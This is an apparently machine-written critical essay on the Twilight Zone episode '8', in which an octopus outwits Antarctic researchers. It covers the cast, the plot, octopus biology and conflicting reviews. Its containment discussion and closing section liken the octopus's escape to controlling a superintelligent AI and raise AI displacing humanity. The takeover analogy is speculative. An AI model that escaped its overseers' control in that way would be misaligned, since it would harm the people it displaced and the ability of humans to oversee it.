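# "8": The Twilight Zone (2019) Episode About an Octopus That Outwits Its Captors

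## The episode, its makers and its characters

"8" is the sixth episode of the second season of *The Twilight Zone*, the 2019 revival of an American anthology series. Researchers at a station in Antarctica catch an octopus of an unknown species. The octopus has come to the station on purpose to study them, and it leaves with the knowledge its kind needs to live on land and displace humanity.

Rod Serling created and hosted the original series, which ran on CBS from 1959 to 1964. Each episode told a new story with new characters, usually with a twist at the end. The revival kept this format, with Jordan Peele, the director of *Get Out*, as host, and lasted two seasons of ten episodes each. CBS All Access, the network's streaming service, released the whole second season on June 25, 2020, as Multichannel News' *Season Two of ‘The Twilight Zone’ on CBS All Access June 25* had announced. Critics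 had received only three of the ten episodes in advance, not including "8". Many of its reviewers probably wrote in a hurry, which may be why they contradict one another on basic facts.

### Writer, directors and cast

Glen Morgan, an executive producer of the revival, wrote the script. He had written or co-written three episodes of its first season, but he is best known for *The X-Files*, in which two FBI agents, Mulder and Scully, investigate the paranormal. In 1993 he and his writing partner James Wong wrote the *X-Files* episode "Ice", in which a team at a remote science station in Alaska drills up an ancient worm in an ice core. The worm gets into people and makes them violent. Because nobody can tell who is carrying one, everyone, including Mulder and Scully, starts to suspect everyone else.

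Wong told Vitaris (1995), in *X-Writers*, that the show was running over budget and needed a story it could confine to one setting. The drilling idea came from a magazine article about Greenland, and the writers moved the drill to Alaska so that the FBI would have jurisdiction. *Chris Carter and Glen Morgan on Strange Arrivals*, on the fan site Eat the Corn, collects details Morgan has added over the years. The magazine was *Science News*, he chose a worm partly because he dislikes worms, and he and Wong admired Howard Hawks and John Carpenter and wanted to isolate their characters.

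Most of this carries over to "8": the ice, the outpost, the small cast, the uncatalogued animal, and the colleagues who are armed or hold grudges. The main difference is the source of the mistrust. In "Ice", people turn on each other because of what a parasitic worm does to them, whereas the crew in "8" were already lying to one another before the octopus appeared. The octopus can also plan, which the worm cannot. Morgan came close to the premise of "8" a year earlier in "Six Degrees of Freedom", a first-season episode he co-wrote, in which the crew of a ship bound for Mars fall out while something outside may be observing them.

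Justin Benson and Aaron Moorhead directed the episode. They had made their name with low-budget science-fiction and horror features, including *Spring* and *The Endless*. Benson usually writes their films and Moorhead runs the camera, but someone else wrote the script for this episode. They have since worked mostly for Marvel, on *Moon Knight*, the second season of *Loki* and *Daredevil: Born Again*. *Daredevil Born Again Directors on Shooting the Season Finale's Epic Fight*, from the Television Academy, covers their work on the last of these.

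None of the three seems to have explained publicly what "8" is about, though the directors occasionally mention the job. Benson told Turner (2020), in *Synchronic*, that the little time they spent around Peele was "quite a treat". In *Synchronic Co-Directors Justin Benson and Aaron Moorhead on Screenwriting, Development, Production, Post*, Benson, Moorhead and Lawson mention the episode while discussing a kind of planning meeting where each department names whatever is likely to slow the shoot. In The Playlist's *Something In The Dirt* (2022), Moorhead recalled how fascinating it was to talk to the episode's writer about *The X-Files*.

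In a podcast interview in November 2020, five months after the release, Morgan traced the scientist in popular stories decade by decade, according to Eat the Corn's notes: the villain of the 1930s, then the 1950s figure who causes the trouble and also fixes it. He wondered what a story of that type would look like now. The notes don't connect this with "8", but the episode's scientists cause the trouble and fix nothing, which seems like one possible answer to his question.

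The cast is small. Joel McHale, best known for the sitcom *Community*, plays Dr. Orson Rudd, who leads the team. Nadia Hilker, whom viewers knew from *The Walking Dead* and who had starred in Benson and Moorhead's *Spring*, plays his second-in-command, Channing Carp. Michelle Ang, a New Zealand actor with a part in the *Fear the Walking Dead* franchise, plays Ling, the Chinese scientist. Brandon Jay McLaren, of *UnREAL* and *Graceland*, plays Frisch. Tim Armstrong, the singer of the punk band Rancid, plays Larry, a bearded technician.

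In CBS News' *It Was A Dream Come True, I Can't Believe It*, McHale recalled shooting the episode in Vancouver for two weeks just before the pandemic. He said he had watched every episode of the original series as a child. He admired Serling for refusing to compromise, was amazed that such frightening stories had reached people's homes in the 1960s, and found Peele "very easy going".

### The story

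Peele's opening narration places the story "at the bottom of the world", where a group of scientists will meet "an entity of vast intelligence". The quotations come from TV Tropes' *Recap / The Twilight Zone 2019 S 2 E 6 Eight*, a fan-written page that reproduces both of his speeches. Viewers therefore learn that the animal is clever well before the crew does.

The crew belongs to a joint American and Chinese venture whose official work is to study the ice and the unfamiliar animals that live under it. According to Joy, in *The Twilight Zone*, they are in the fourth month of a six-month stay. Something drags two of them into the water and kills them. The others find blood, and then an octopus hiding in a cooler. After arguing about whether to kill it, they put it in a tank in the lab. It gets out, kills again and steals a phone. As the survivors try to work out what they are dealing with,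 it emerges that the Americans and Ling have both secretly been after this animal, for different reasons. The octopus breaks into the station's genetic software, teaches itself gene editing, the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA, and works out how to adapt its own body to land. It then slips back into the sea, begins to change, and passes the method on to others of its kind. The episode ends before their invasion begins.

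The episode is set at a station in Antarctica, as "the bottom of the world" should make clear, but several reviewers place it elsewhere. The A.V. Club's *It’s humanity versus cephalopods in an eerie but soggy Twilight Zone* refers to an "arctic base", and TV Obsessive also places the expedition in the north. Wilson (2020), in *The Twilight Zone season 2, episode 6 recap*, describes a deep-sea station, and Den of Geek's *The Twilight Zone Season 2 Episode 6 Review* describes an undersea lab. The crew dives from the station into the water under the ice, which is presumably why some reviews place the station on the seabed.

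"8" runs about half an hour, which makes it one of the shortest episodes of the revival. Betancourt gives 31 minutes, and Den of Geek and The Review Geek's *The Twilight Zone Season 2 Episode 6 Recap Review* both give 30. The Workprint's *The Twilight Zone "8" Review and Ending Explained* mistakenly treats the episode as an hour long and blames the length for a sagging middle.

Early in the episode, the crew watches a nature documentary whose narrator sounds like Rod Serling, who died in 1975. The reviewers at Den of Geek and The A.V. Club both believed it was Serling, since he narrated Jacques Cousteau's undersea films for American television, though the A.V. Club reviewer couldn't identify the clip. The Workprint credits the voice to Mark Silverman, an impersonator who plays Serling in a Disney park attraction and had already played him in the revival's first-season finale. That page is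 careless about other things, but Silverman is more likely because the credit is specific and fits his previous work, whereas the reviewers were judging by ear.

The same page describes a joke in the set, where the station's technology comes from a company called Whipple. The name refers to "The Brain Center at Whipple's", a 1964 episode in which a factory owner replaces his workers with machines and finally loses his own job to one. The page also explains some of the confusion over the octopus's name. Ling names her octopuses after members of the punk band the Ramones, including Joey and Dee Dee. TV Obsessive calls the captured octopus "Dee Dee", while TV Tropes calls it "8".

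### What each of them wants from the octopus

Frisch and Larry want the octopus dead. Their position is the simplest in the story and, given how things turn out, the soundest. The octopus, now in a tank, has killed two of their colleagues, and neither man has any emotional or professional stake in rare sea animals. Frisch is not always cautious, though. Earlier, while stoned, he argued for diving to look for the missing pair, but Rudd forbade it.

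Rudd and Channing want the octopus alive because, under cover of the official expedition, they have agreed to deliver one of its kind to a buyer, a pharmaceutical company that Den of Geek names as Troxell. The A.V. Club describes researchers who hope to transform pain medicine and develop life-saving drugs, and The Workprint describes Rudd as a stubborn idealist who believes that his work will save lives. But he has hidden the arrangement from the people whose lives depend on his judgment, so when he resists killing the octopus, they can't know that he has a contract to fulfil.

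Ling is harder to read, partly because she doesn't speak English and talks to the others through a translation app. At first she seems to be the only person on the station who cares about the octopus for its own sake. She argues that it may be an unrecorded species. She also speaks of the ancestors that humans and octopuses shared millions of years ago, and suggests that the animal may have evolved an intelligence of its own, much as humans did.

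In fact, she has come for its genes. Her backers in China want to find the stretch of its DNA that resembles human DNA and use it to produce people who can live both in the sea and on land. Reviewers agree on this plan but differ on its purpose. CBR describes a Chinese government project to breed super-soldiers and a new undersea branch of humanity, and adds that the government had already researched the animal's abilities. The Review Geek also mentions a weapon. The A.V. Club mentions only "associates back home" and future generations, and nothing military. The plan to make a new kind of human is therefore better supported than the plan to make soldiers.

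Ling's protectiveness doesn't really conflict with her plan, which makes her a better character than a plain impostor. She needs the octopus alive and seems to mean what she says about its mind, but she still intends to use it. She also understands the science better than anyone else on the station. In the story, the kinship between human and octopus genes that she hopes to exploit is real, and the octopus exploits it too.

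These aims change how the early debate over killing the octopus reads. The three people who most want it alive, Rudd, Channing and Ling, each stand to gain from it, and none of them can give the real reason. The debate is instead about scientific duty, and whether destroying a possibly unique creature would betray the crew's mission. The two who want it dead are not told the real reasons for keeping it alive. Nobody tries simply to keep the octopus where it is until they understand it, because Rudd and Channing want to get it to Troxell and Ling wants a genetic sample.

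Rudd eventually admits as much: "We're both trying to take from this animal what we don't have." He adds that human beings have always behaved this way. TV Tropes quotes the speech without naming the speaker, but The A.V. Club lists the sentence among McHale's stiff lines, so the speaker is Rudd. "Both" presumably means his side and Ling's. The description also fits the octopus, which came to the station to take something the humans had and it lacked.

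## How the researchers lose control of the octopus

The octopus gets from the sea into the station and back again in a few steps, and ordinary precautions would probably have stopped it at most of them. The exception comes near the end, when it does something that even a careful crew might not have anticipated.

### Into the tank

The trouble starts when something pulls two researchers into the water at the spot where the crew dives under the ice. The water turns red while others relax in their cabins. Theme Ontology's *8*, an entry in a database that sorts stories by theme, lists a shark as the first killer. None of the reviewers mentions a shark attack, and the mistake may come from the documentary the crew watches, which Den of Geek says is about sharks.

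Nobody suspects an octopus yet, which is reasonable because octopuses don't hunt people. But the crew had come to look for unrecorded animals, and they apparently left two people unguarded beside open water.

According to The Workprint, the dive goes ahead even though Rudd forbade it. The crew then follows a trail of slime to a shaking cooler and finds what looks like an ordinary octopus inside. Accounts differ on how much the crew knows by this point. The Workprint says they already have a corpse with marks across its face, which would mean they knowingly bring a likely killer into their workplace. According to The Review Geek, Channing and a few others are still trying to recover the missing pair while the rest carry the octopus up to the lab. In that case, the crew would be bringing in a suspect and then leaving it there after finding the evidence.

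Either way, the decision to keep the octopus alive helps it a great deal. Octopuses can survive only briefly out of water, so one that crept into the station by itself would soon have had to leave. The crew's tank of water lets this one stay in the lab.

The researchers are treating the octopus as a research specimen, and the usual standards for keeping one mostly concern its welfare. *Cephalopods in neuroscience*, a review of the rules for research on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, quotes a directive under which captive animals should have "a degree of control and choice over their environment". That is sensible for a stressed animal in a university basement, but it doesn't help with containment, which means keeping a being where it can't act on the outside world without its keepers' consent.

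The octopus watches the crew from its tank while they discuss what its intelligence might mean. Superpowered Fancast's reviewer thought that the octopus seemed to understand them and was studying them for its own purposes. The crew could have covered the tank or talked in another room, but they didn't suspect that the octopus might be studying them.

### Out of the tank

The octopus then escapes. Only CBR explains how, saying that the octopus reads minds and uses telekinesis. This is probably wrong, because no other reviewer mentions telekinesis. TV Obsessive's reviewer would probably have mentioned it, since he went through the parts of the plot that he couldn't make sense of, including the phone hacking and the rewriting of DNA. A real octopus can use its arms to get out of a poorly closed tank, and nobody seems to have been guarding this one.

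The octopus finds Larry at his computer, wraps itself around him and strangles him. It kills at least one more person, and in the scene that reviewers remember best, it pulls out a crew member's eye with its suckers. Larry was one of the two people who wanted the octopus dead, and his death removes one of the few who had judged the danger correctly. No reviewer suggests that it chose him because he wanted it dead.

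The survivors now believe, correctly but incompletely, that they are dealing with a very dangerous predator. They hide and try to contact a satellite. The octopus is hard to find because it can turn invisible, according to Den of Geek, CBR and Theme Ontology, and because it travels through the pipes or ventilation ducts. They can hurt it, though. Joy mentions that someone cuts off a tentacle. Mesh over the vents would have kept it in one room, where a few people with blades might have had a chance against it.

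Next the octopus steals a device. According to CBR, this is Channing's phone, which Ling has already stolen, and the octopus tracks it down through the ventilation system. The Workprint describes a handheld computer, TV Obsessive refers to Chinese phones, and The Review Geek says the octopus hacks Ling's computer, where she keeps her research. Most of these accounts are consistent if the octopus takes a phone and uses it to reach Ling's work, but whose phone it is remains unclear.

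Who owns the device matters less than what the octopus can reach with it. The device, or something it connects to, gives the octopus both Ling's genetic research and gene-editing software. A password or a computer kept off the network might have prevented this, and it is odd that the station had neither when the Americans and Ling were hiding their plans from each other. Their secrecy also made the theft harder to deal with. If CBR is right about the phone, Ling couldn't report it missing without admitting that she had taken it.

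The survivors learn what the octopus wants by watching its work on their screens. It reverses Ling's plan and works out how to alter its own kind to live on land. Theme Ontology describes it adding certain human genes to its genome, whereas TV Insider's *‘The Twilight Zone’ Season 2* describes it manipulating the gene the humans were studying. Both may be describing the same scene.

TV Insider reports that Rudd is still alive and realises with horror that sea life could now come ashore and wipe out humanity. CBR also describes survivors watching the screens. Show Snob reports that the octopus kills the whole crew one by one, which can't be right if it means they all died before this scene, but could be right if they died afterwards. No reviewer mentions anyone cutting the power or shutting the software down.

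Finally, the octopus goes back into the sea. The station had an opening to the water because the crew dived from it, and closing that opening was the last ordinary precaution available. In the water, the octopus grows and glows while others of its kind gather around it. According to CBR, it signals to them how to change. Killing this one octopus would then no longer solve the problem.

### The capture as part of a plan

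The twist is that the octopus sneaked into the station on purpose. The A.V. Club's reviewer says it wanted to study the genetic code that humans share with it. CBR calls the capture a trap, and according to Joy, the octopus is playing both the Americans and Ling. The slime trail and the shaking cooler made it easy to find, which would make sense if it wanted to be caught.

It is less clear how much of the rest the octopus planned. To have come for Ling's software, it would have needed to know about the software while still in the sea, and none of the reviewers explains how it could. Mind-reading could explain it, but only CBR reports that ability, and only once the octopus is in the station. A more modest reading is that the octopus came to learn about humans, found the gene-editing tools while it was there, and worked out what they were for.

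The plan was also risky, because the octopus had just killed two people and Frisch and Larry wanted to kill it immediately. It survived because the other three each had a private reason to keep it alive, and it could hardly have counted on that unless it knew those reasons too.

On either reading, the crew mistakenly took the capture as evidence that they were in control, when the octopus could easily get back anything it had lost. They never asked why an animal able to drag two adults into the sea would then climb into a picnic box.

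### Ineptitude or intelligence?

Superpowered Fancast's reviewer found the octopus underwhelming because most of its sabotage and escapes depend more on "the ineptitude of the researchers" than on its own cleverness. That criticism is mostly fair of the escapes.

In 2016 the National Aquarium of New Zealand announced that Inky, a common New Zealand octopus about the size of a rugby ball, had escaped. *Inky the Octopus Stages Daring Nighttime Escape From New Zealand Aquarium* (Clarke, 2016) reported that a handler had apparently left the top of his tank slightly open. Inky seems to have squeezed out at night, crossed the floor and gone down a drainpipe that led to the sea. *Octopus escapes from New Zealand aquarium* (DW, 2016) reported that staff worked out the route from his wet trail, and that reports were unclear about the date. *Inky's Daring Escape Shows How Smart Octopuses Are* (Malik,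 2016) reported that staff had noticed he was missing three months before the story came out.

Inky did much of what the octopus in "8" does. He got out of his tank, moved through a drainpipe and reached the ocean unseen. Unlike the octopus in the episode, he is not thought to have had a plan for humanity. His escape took curiosity, a soft body and two human oversights. Either a secure lid or a grille over the drain would probably have kept him in.

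By that standard, better precautions could have prevented most of what goes wrong at the station. The crew could have watched the divers, left the octopus outside the lab, locked and guarded the tank, covered the vents, protected the software and closed the way back to the sea. They didn't need to know that the octopus was a genius to do any of this, and several of these measures would also have made sense against a seal or a dishonest colleague.

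The researchers lose control because of the octopus's intelligence as well as their own carelessness. Their carelessness lets it steal a phone, but an ordinary octopus could not have used one. To get anything from the phone, this octopus has to understand what a phone is, follow the research it finds, learn a difficult branch of biology and apply it to its own body.

The crew also has a partial excuse. Knowing that the octopus killed people gave them no reason to hide their phones from it, and they based their expectations on how octopuses normally behave. The excuse gets weaker as the evidence builds up, especially for Ling, who had already suggested that the octopus had evolved an intelligence of its own.

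The octopus gets past a weak tank and an unprotected computer. It never faces a strong tank or a protected computer, so viewers don't learn whether good precautions would have been enough. The reviewer's complaint is perhaps best understood as a complaint about the script, which calls for a brilliant animal but rarely gives it a difficult obstacle.

### What real octopuses can do

Some of the octopus's abilities are exaggerations of real ones. Octopuses and their relatives change colour by using muscles to open and close tiny sacs of pigment in the skin, and many can also change the skin's texture. In a book excerpt hosted by the National Center for Science Education, an underwater photographer describes a cuttlefish that looked almost exactly like coral. Within a minute it had become smooth, lighter in colour and streamlined, and it jetted away.

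This is camouflage, though, and the animal is still visible to anyone who knows where to look. Den of Geek compares the fictional octopus's invisibility to that of the glass octopus, a real species with a mostly transparent body. But the glass octopus is transparent all the time, its eyes and gut still show, and it is much smaller than the animal in the episode. No known octopus can switch between solid and transparent.

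Octopuses also use tools. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses in Indonesia that dug up discarded coconut shell halves, carried them across the seabed and later hid inside them. A shell is awkward to carry and offers little protection while being carried, so the octopus seems to be collecting it for later use. This is impressive for a mollusc, but much simpler than using software.

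According to The Conversation, an octopus has about 500 million nerve cells, roughly as many as a marmoset, while a human has 86 billion. Cell counts are a crude guide to intelligence, particularly for an animal with most of its nerve cells in its arms. Experiments are a better guide, and they also show what octopuses are like to work with. *Pull or Push?*, a puzzle-solving study, kept each octopus behind a clear partition in its own tank before the trials. It warns that octopuses pounce on new moving objects, often handle equipment until it breaks, and can behave differently when observers are present. A real octopus with a stolen phone would most likely pull it about for a while and lose interest.

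The setting is realistic in one respect, because octopuses do live around Antarctica. One of them, *Megaleledone setebos*, is the closest living match to the ancestor of many deep-sea species. Benningfield's *Ancestral Octopus* explains that its relatives moved into deep water more than 30 million years ago, then spread north into the world's oceans about 15 million years ago along a current of dense, salty water.

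Ling's evolutionary history is roughly right too. According to Theme Ontology, she says that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm that lived 700 million years ago. Biologists also picture a small, simple, worm-like animal, but they more often date it to around 600 million years ago. No one has found its fossil, and estimates based on the rate of genetic change differ by more than 100 million years, with Ling's figure at the older end.

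Humans and octopuses inherited many of the same genes from that ancestor. But the octopus already has those genes, and they have never enabled it to live on land. To get something new from human DNA, it would have to look at the parts that differ.

### Editing RNA and editing DNA

Real octopuses alter their own genetic messages on a huge scale, partly to cope with cold, which makes the episode's ending slightly less silly than it sounds.

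To make a protein, a cell copies a gene from its DNA into RNA, a temporary copy, and builds the protein from that. In RNA editing, an enzyme changes single letters of the copy before the cell uses it, usually turning an A into inosine, which the cell reads as a G. The protein can then come out slightly different even though the gene is unchanged. Humans also edit RNA, but this rarely changes their proteins, whereas in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish it does so at tens of thousands of places, especially in the nervous system.

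Potassium channels are tiny gates that help nerve cells reset after each signal, and cold slows these gates down. In 2012, Sandra Garrett and Joshua Rosenthal compared an Antarctic octopus with a tropical one, expecting to find that the gene for the channel had evolved differently. The two genes were nearly identical, and so were the channels they produced without RNA editing. But the Antarctic octopus heavily edited its RNA at one position, which made the gate close faster, while the tropical octopus rarely made this edit.

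A single animal can also adjust its RNA editing as the temperature changes. In 2023 Matthew Birk, Rosenthal and colleagues kept California two-spot octopuses in warm or cold water and found that editing changed at more than 20,000 places. It nearly always increased in the cold. The shift began within hours and took a few days to settle.

RNA editing resembles what happens in "8", where an octopus from freezing water rewrites itself to suit a new environment, but RNA copies don't last. When the water warms up, the cell makes new copies and edits them less. The young inherit the DNA and the ability to edit RNA, but not their parents' particular edits. The octopus also doesn't decide to make these edits, just as a person doesn't decide to tan.

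It is possible to change these animals' inherited DNA, but so far only people have done it. In July 2020, about a month after the episode came out, Karen Crawford, Rosenthal and colleagues at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts reported the first knockout, or disabling, of a gene in a cephalopod. They used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on very early embryos of the longfin squid. They targeted a gene needed for pigment, and the treated squid hatched with little or no colour in their eyes and skin.

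The researchers worked on embryos because a change made in the first cell or two is copied into nearly every cell as the animal grows. The octopus in the episode is already an adult, so it would have to edit a vast number of existing cells, many of which have already formed the organs it wants to change. Ling's plan is more plausible on this point because, according to TV Insider, she intends to edit a human egg.

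Disabling one pigment gene is also much easier than designing a land animal. Water supports an octopus's weight and supplies its gills with oxygen. On land, it would need something to hold its body up, a different way to breathe, and skin that didn't dry out, and these changes would involve many genes working together. A signal could at best carry instructions for the edit to the other octopuses, and each would still need a way to make it in its own body.

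## How critics read and rated the episode

Critics disagreed widely about "8", and more disliked it than liked it. Den of Geek gave it the highest score, and its reviewer thought it close to perfect until the ending. Zinos-Amaro (2020) gave it the lowest score in *Twilight Zone*, a review of the whole season for the small publisher Hex. He thought the documentary the crew watches was the best thing in the episode. Joy, of Sci-Fi Bulletin, and Ian D. Hall, of Liverpool Sound and Vision, were lukewarm. Wilson, of Ready Steady Cut, and the reviewers at The A.V. Club and The Review Geek were disappointed.

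The rankings differ even more. Bloody Disgusting, a horror site, put the episode second of the season's ten, and Munro (2020), in *TV Review*, put it fifth. Roffman (2020), in *Ranking THE TWILIGHT ZONE Season 2 Episodes*, put it last, saying only that she admired Morgan's writing but this episode "just didn't connect". Dread Central's *The Ultimate Ranking Of Jordan Peele's 'The Twilight Zone'* and TVLine's 2026 list, *All 20 Episodes Of Jordan Peele's Twilight Zone Reboot, Ranked*, both cover the revival's full 20 episodes.

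| Critic or outlet | Verdict on "8" |
|---|---|
| Den of Geek | 4 out of 5 |
| Joy | 6 out of 10 |
| Hall | 3 stars |
| The A.V. Club | C+ |
| The Review Geek | 2.5 out of 5 |
| Wilson | 2, probably out of 5 |
| Zinos-Amaro | 1 out of 5 |
| Bloody Disgusting | 2nd of the season's 10 |
| Munro | 5th of the season's 10 |
| Roffman | 10th of the season's 10 |
| TVLine | 15th of the revival's 20 |
| Dread Central | 18th of the revival's 20 |

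Despite their different overall placings, the last two lists in effect both rank "8" eighth of the second season's ten episodes, since each has exactly two episodes from that season below it. Rotten Tomatoes, which pools critics' verdicts, lists the episode without a score.

These critics disagreed about the rest of the season too. Zinos-Amaro gave 1 out of 5 to both "8" and "Among the Untrodden", the episode that Bloody Disgusting ranked first. Bloody Disgusting ranked Munro's favourite, "The Who of You", last. One low placing for "8" is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in it, though several together are stronger evidence.

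The critics disagreed partly because they judged the episode by different standards. Bloody Disgusting judged "8" as aquatic horror and liked it for being odd and risky. TV Obsessive's reviewer judged it as an episode of *The Twilight Zone* and thought it belonged to another series, writing that nothing would have seemed out of place with the stars of *The X-Files* in the lead roles. TVLine also objected that the series was never suited to this kind of story. But Wilson accepted the episode as a creature feature and still thought it was not a very good one.

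### What critics thought it was about

Most of the critics who looked for a meaning found roughly the same one, that people treat other living things as theirs to use and suffer for it. TV Insider describes the twist as a backfiring attempt to exploit another species. Hall writes more angrily that human curiosity always gives way to a wish for control and profit. CBR blames curiosity itself for dooming life on land. The story is closer to Hall's view, because everyone at the station who wants to study the octopus has a buyer or sponsor waiting.

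The theft of Ling's research fits this reading well. She wants to give humans the sea, and the octopus uses her work to give its own kind the land, a symmetry that Show Snob's reviewer also noticed. The opening fits less well, because the octopus starts killing before anyone has caught or harmed it. Human greed gives the octopus the means to replace people, but nothing in the reviewers' accounts suggests that greed is its reason for doing so.

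John Edward Betancourt, who loved the episode and reviewed it for Nerds That Geek, extended the point to the environment. In his reading, people come to harm because they see everything as a resource. The setting supports this, since the crew is studying how climate change affects the animals under the ice, and Den of Geek adds that warming has displaced some of them. The Workprint goes further and reads the octopus as the planet answering back. That seems a stretch, because the octopus wants to move ashore rather than restore the ice, which is presumably what the planet would want.

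Peele's closing narration, which TV Tropes reproduces, weakens any reading of the episode as being about punishment. He asks whether humanity's role was always to prepare the world for its true inheritors. If so, a kinder and more honest crew would have been replaced too, perhaps a little later. Theme Ontology lists the main theme as displacement by a rising new species. That reading is duller than the moral ones but closer to what Peele says.

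Parker J. Cole, a Christian author and radio host, interprets the episode religiously in Lorehaven's *Jordan Peele's Twilight Zone Newest Season Executes like Modern Day Parables* (2020). Cole believes that God gave humans dominion over the Earth and called them to be good stewards of it, and sees the episode as a warning against confusing dominion with subjugation. Cole cites a scene in which the octopus watches the scientists as dispassionately as they would watch an octopus. The scene is a good choice because it briefly puts the humans in the position of the specimen. But the octopus behaves at least as badly as the scientists when it gets the chance to dominate, so the episode only shows a new species doing the subjugating and never shows what good stewardship would look like.

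Cole also titles the discussion "Eight Brains vs Eight Brains" and counts eight scientists, which would give the episode's title a second meaning. No other reviewer gives that number.

The A.V. Club's reviewer suggested a political reading, in which the octopuses may win because they work together while the humans argue, but admitted that this idea stays mostly below the surface. The ending supports it, as one octopus shares what it has learned with the others at once, while the humans have hidden things from each other throughout the episode. Arguing is only part of the humans' trouble, though, since Rudd, Channing and Ling all agreed on the crew's worst decision, which was to keep the octopus alive.

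Den of Geek's reviewer sided with the octopus, arguing that all the humans are bad and want something from it. This is true of the three schemers, but Frisch and Larry want only its death. Larry gets strangled anyway, which makes it harder to sympathize with the octopus.

TV Obsessive's reviewer couldn't identify a theme in "8". He saw a strong effort to make a point in the first season, even when it failed, but thought the second season's episodes were polished and had little substance. Wilson similarly found "8" less meaningful than intended. Other critics welcomed the change between seasons. Munro was relieved that the second season had toned down the first's heavy-handed commentary, and Bloody Disgusting complained that social messages had got in the way of the earlier stories.

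"Unrecognisable" is too strong, since Rudd states the theme of exploitation in his speech about taking from the octopus what people lack, and the critics who found a meaning mostly agreed with one another. A fairer complaint would be that the episode doesn't develop its theme after stating it.

### The main complaints

Critics thought the episode borrowed too much. Nearly all of them mentioned *Alien* (1979), in which a company secretly diverts a spaceship's crew to collect a deadly creature, or John Carpenter's *The Thing* (1982), in which an alien that can imitate people gets into an Antarctic station. Joy added *The Abyss*, *Leviathan* and *Life*, but noted that at least the severed tentacle doesn't spray acid. Zinos-Amaro named "Ice", the *Outer Limits* episode "Nest", and *Underwater*, a film released only months earlier.

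The episode at least borrows openly. One A.V. Club reader pointed out that the NYBY station shares its name with Christian Nyby, who directed *The Thing from Another World*, the 1951 film of the story that Carpenter later adapted. The name is very unlikely to be an accident, since Morgan admired both Carpenter and Howard Hawks, who produced the 1951 film. Betancourt called the episode a "love letter" to *Alien* and *The Thing*, and Munro conceded that it wasn't very original but thought the directors had made it well.

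Den of Geek's comparison to *Alien* is the most useful. Rudd's secret contract resembles the company's secret order in that film, and Ling at first looks like Ripley, the heroine viewers expect to survive. But Ling is trying to help the monster, and then turns out to want its genes. The episode makes decent use of the borrowed plot, since viewers who know *Alien* are more likely to misjudge her. Its debt to *The Thing* is shallower, because that film's fear comes from not knowing who is still human, and the octopus can hide in a room but can't pass for a colleague.

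The A.V. Club's main objection was that the episode talks about its ideas instead of showing them. Its reviewer admired Benson and Moorhead's films and thought the episode gave them too little to do. The characters discuss their choices at length and seldom act on them. Zinos-Amaro mocked a clumsy but accurate exchange about the characters' problem, in which one says they can't enter the water until they know what happened to the missing pair, and another asks how they can find out without entering it.

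Munro gives the best defense of the episode, praising its startling images, stark atmosphere and effects that looked surprisingly good for the budget. Even TV Obsessive's reviewer admired the sets, the camerawork and the killings. He was amazed that an episode with a torn-out eye had kept a TV-PG rating, but Rotten Tomatoes lists it as TV-MA, for mature audiences, which is more plausible.

Praise for the episode's images doesn't quite answer the complaint that the best ones have little to do with its ideas. The exception is the final image, of the octopus glowing in the sea as it changes, which The A.V. Club's reviewer called gorgeous. The episode then ends before any octopus walks on land, and even Den of Geek's admiring reviewer felt cheated.

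Two critics found the characters thin. Cole, who liked the episode, thought the short running time had forced the directors to choose between plot and character. In Cole's view, they chose plot and used the cast to explain things, which made it hard to care when the octopus choked someone. Hall thought the story needed the length of a film so that viewers could get to know Rudd and Ling.

Several critics defended the actors, though not necessarily the characters. Dread Central's writer almost gave up during the first half but was delighted by the second, and credited the cast with selling a story the writer hadn't expected to want. The Workprint preferred the first half, finding it tense and effective, and thought the second fell apart once the octopus starts working on its DNA. Critics also disagreed about McHale. The Workprint praised his performance as Rudd, but The A.V. Club's reviewer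 couldn't decide whether he was wrong for the part or whether nobody could have delivered the lines.

Critics found the ending hard to believe, whether or not they liked the episode. TV Obsessive's reviewer couldn't accept an octopus that teaches itself gene editing, and argued that the original series usually left open the possibility of a reasonable explanation. Wilson found this part misguided and silly. Among the episode's supporters, Munro thought the last stretch was perhaps a little too daft. Den of Geek's reviewer admitted that it wasn't clear how the octopus could alter itself so quickly, but forgave the device, calling it "Deus ex octopus".

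Whether the episode's silliness is forgivable depends largely on whether it is intentional. Munro found the episode "knowingly pulpy", which would make the silliness part of the fun. The Workprint says that the episode plays its ending straight, without signaling that viewers may laugh. The Workprint is probably right about the tone, since Peele's narration is solemn and the final scene is apparently meant to frighten.

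Critics also disagreed about the ending's bleakness. Betancourt enjoyed the sense of doom, which stayed with him afterwards. Colavito, in *Review of Jordan Peele's The Twilight Zone Season 2*, complained that most of the season's episodes end on depressing notes without the clever inevitability of the best original ones, and offered "8" as perhaps the best example. The story may not prepare for its ending well enough to make it feel inevitable, since the octopus masters genetics so suddenly. TV Insider ranked the season's ten twists from most to least predictable and put "8" seventh, although Superpowered Fancast's reviewer wasn't surprised by it.

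Only The Review Geek objected to the sinister programme of Ling, the Chinese scientist. It said the suggestion that China wants to turn the octopus into a weapon was a dig in bad taste. Two readers of The A.V. Club's review couldn't believe that a Chinese scientist on a joint expedition would speak no English, and one called it a contrived plot device.

The American series does not treat the two nations evenly, although CBR calls neither side trustworthy and Joy describes mistrust between them. The Americans' secret involves painkillers, while the Chinese secret, in some accounts, is an uglier one involving super-soldiers.

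How serious this is depends on who raises the military plan. Theme Ontology records that someone "suggested" a military purpose and that Ling "was accused" of wanting to create hybrids. If her American colleagues make the accusation, the episode may be depicting their suspicion as much as endorsing it.

### Whether any critic mentions AI

None of these critics connects "8" with AI, though some had AI in mind when writing about another episode of the season, "Meet in the Middle", in which a man falls for a voice in his head. It reminded the writer at Gizmodo Australia of *Her*, the film about a man in love with an AI. The same article describes "8" only as a gruesome creature feature. A reader's comment under Cole's essay also brings up AI, again about "Meet in the Middle".

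## The story compared with controlling an AI smarter than people

Neither the makers of "8" nor its critics have connected the episode with AI. The comparison below fits some parts of the story much better than others.

In his closing narration, as TV Tropes quotes it, Peele asks whether humanity's role has always been "not to rule this world, but to prime it". This is a slightly odd description of the episode, since octopuses existed long before people did, and this one takes only some research and some software from humans. It would describe AI better, because people build AI on purpose and train it largely on human writing. If a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, ever displaced humanity, people would have laid the foundation for it.

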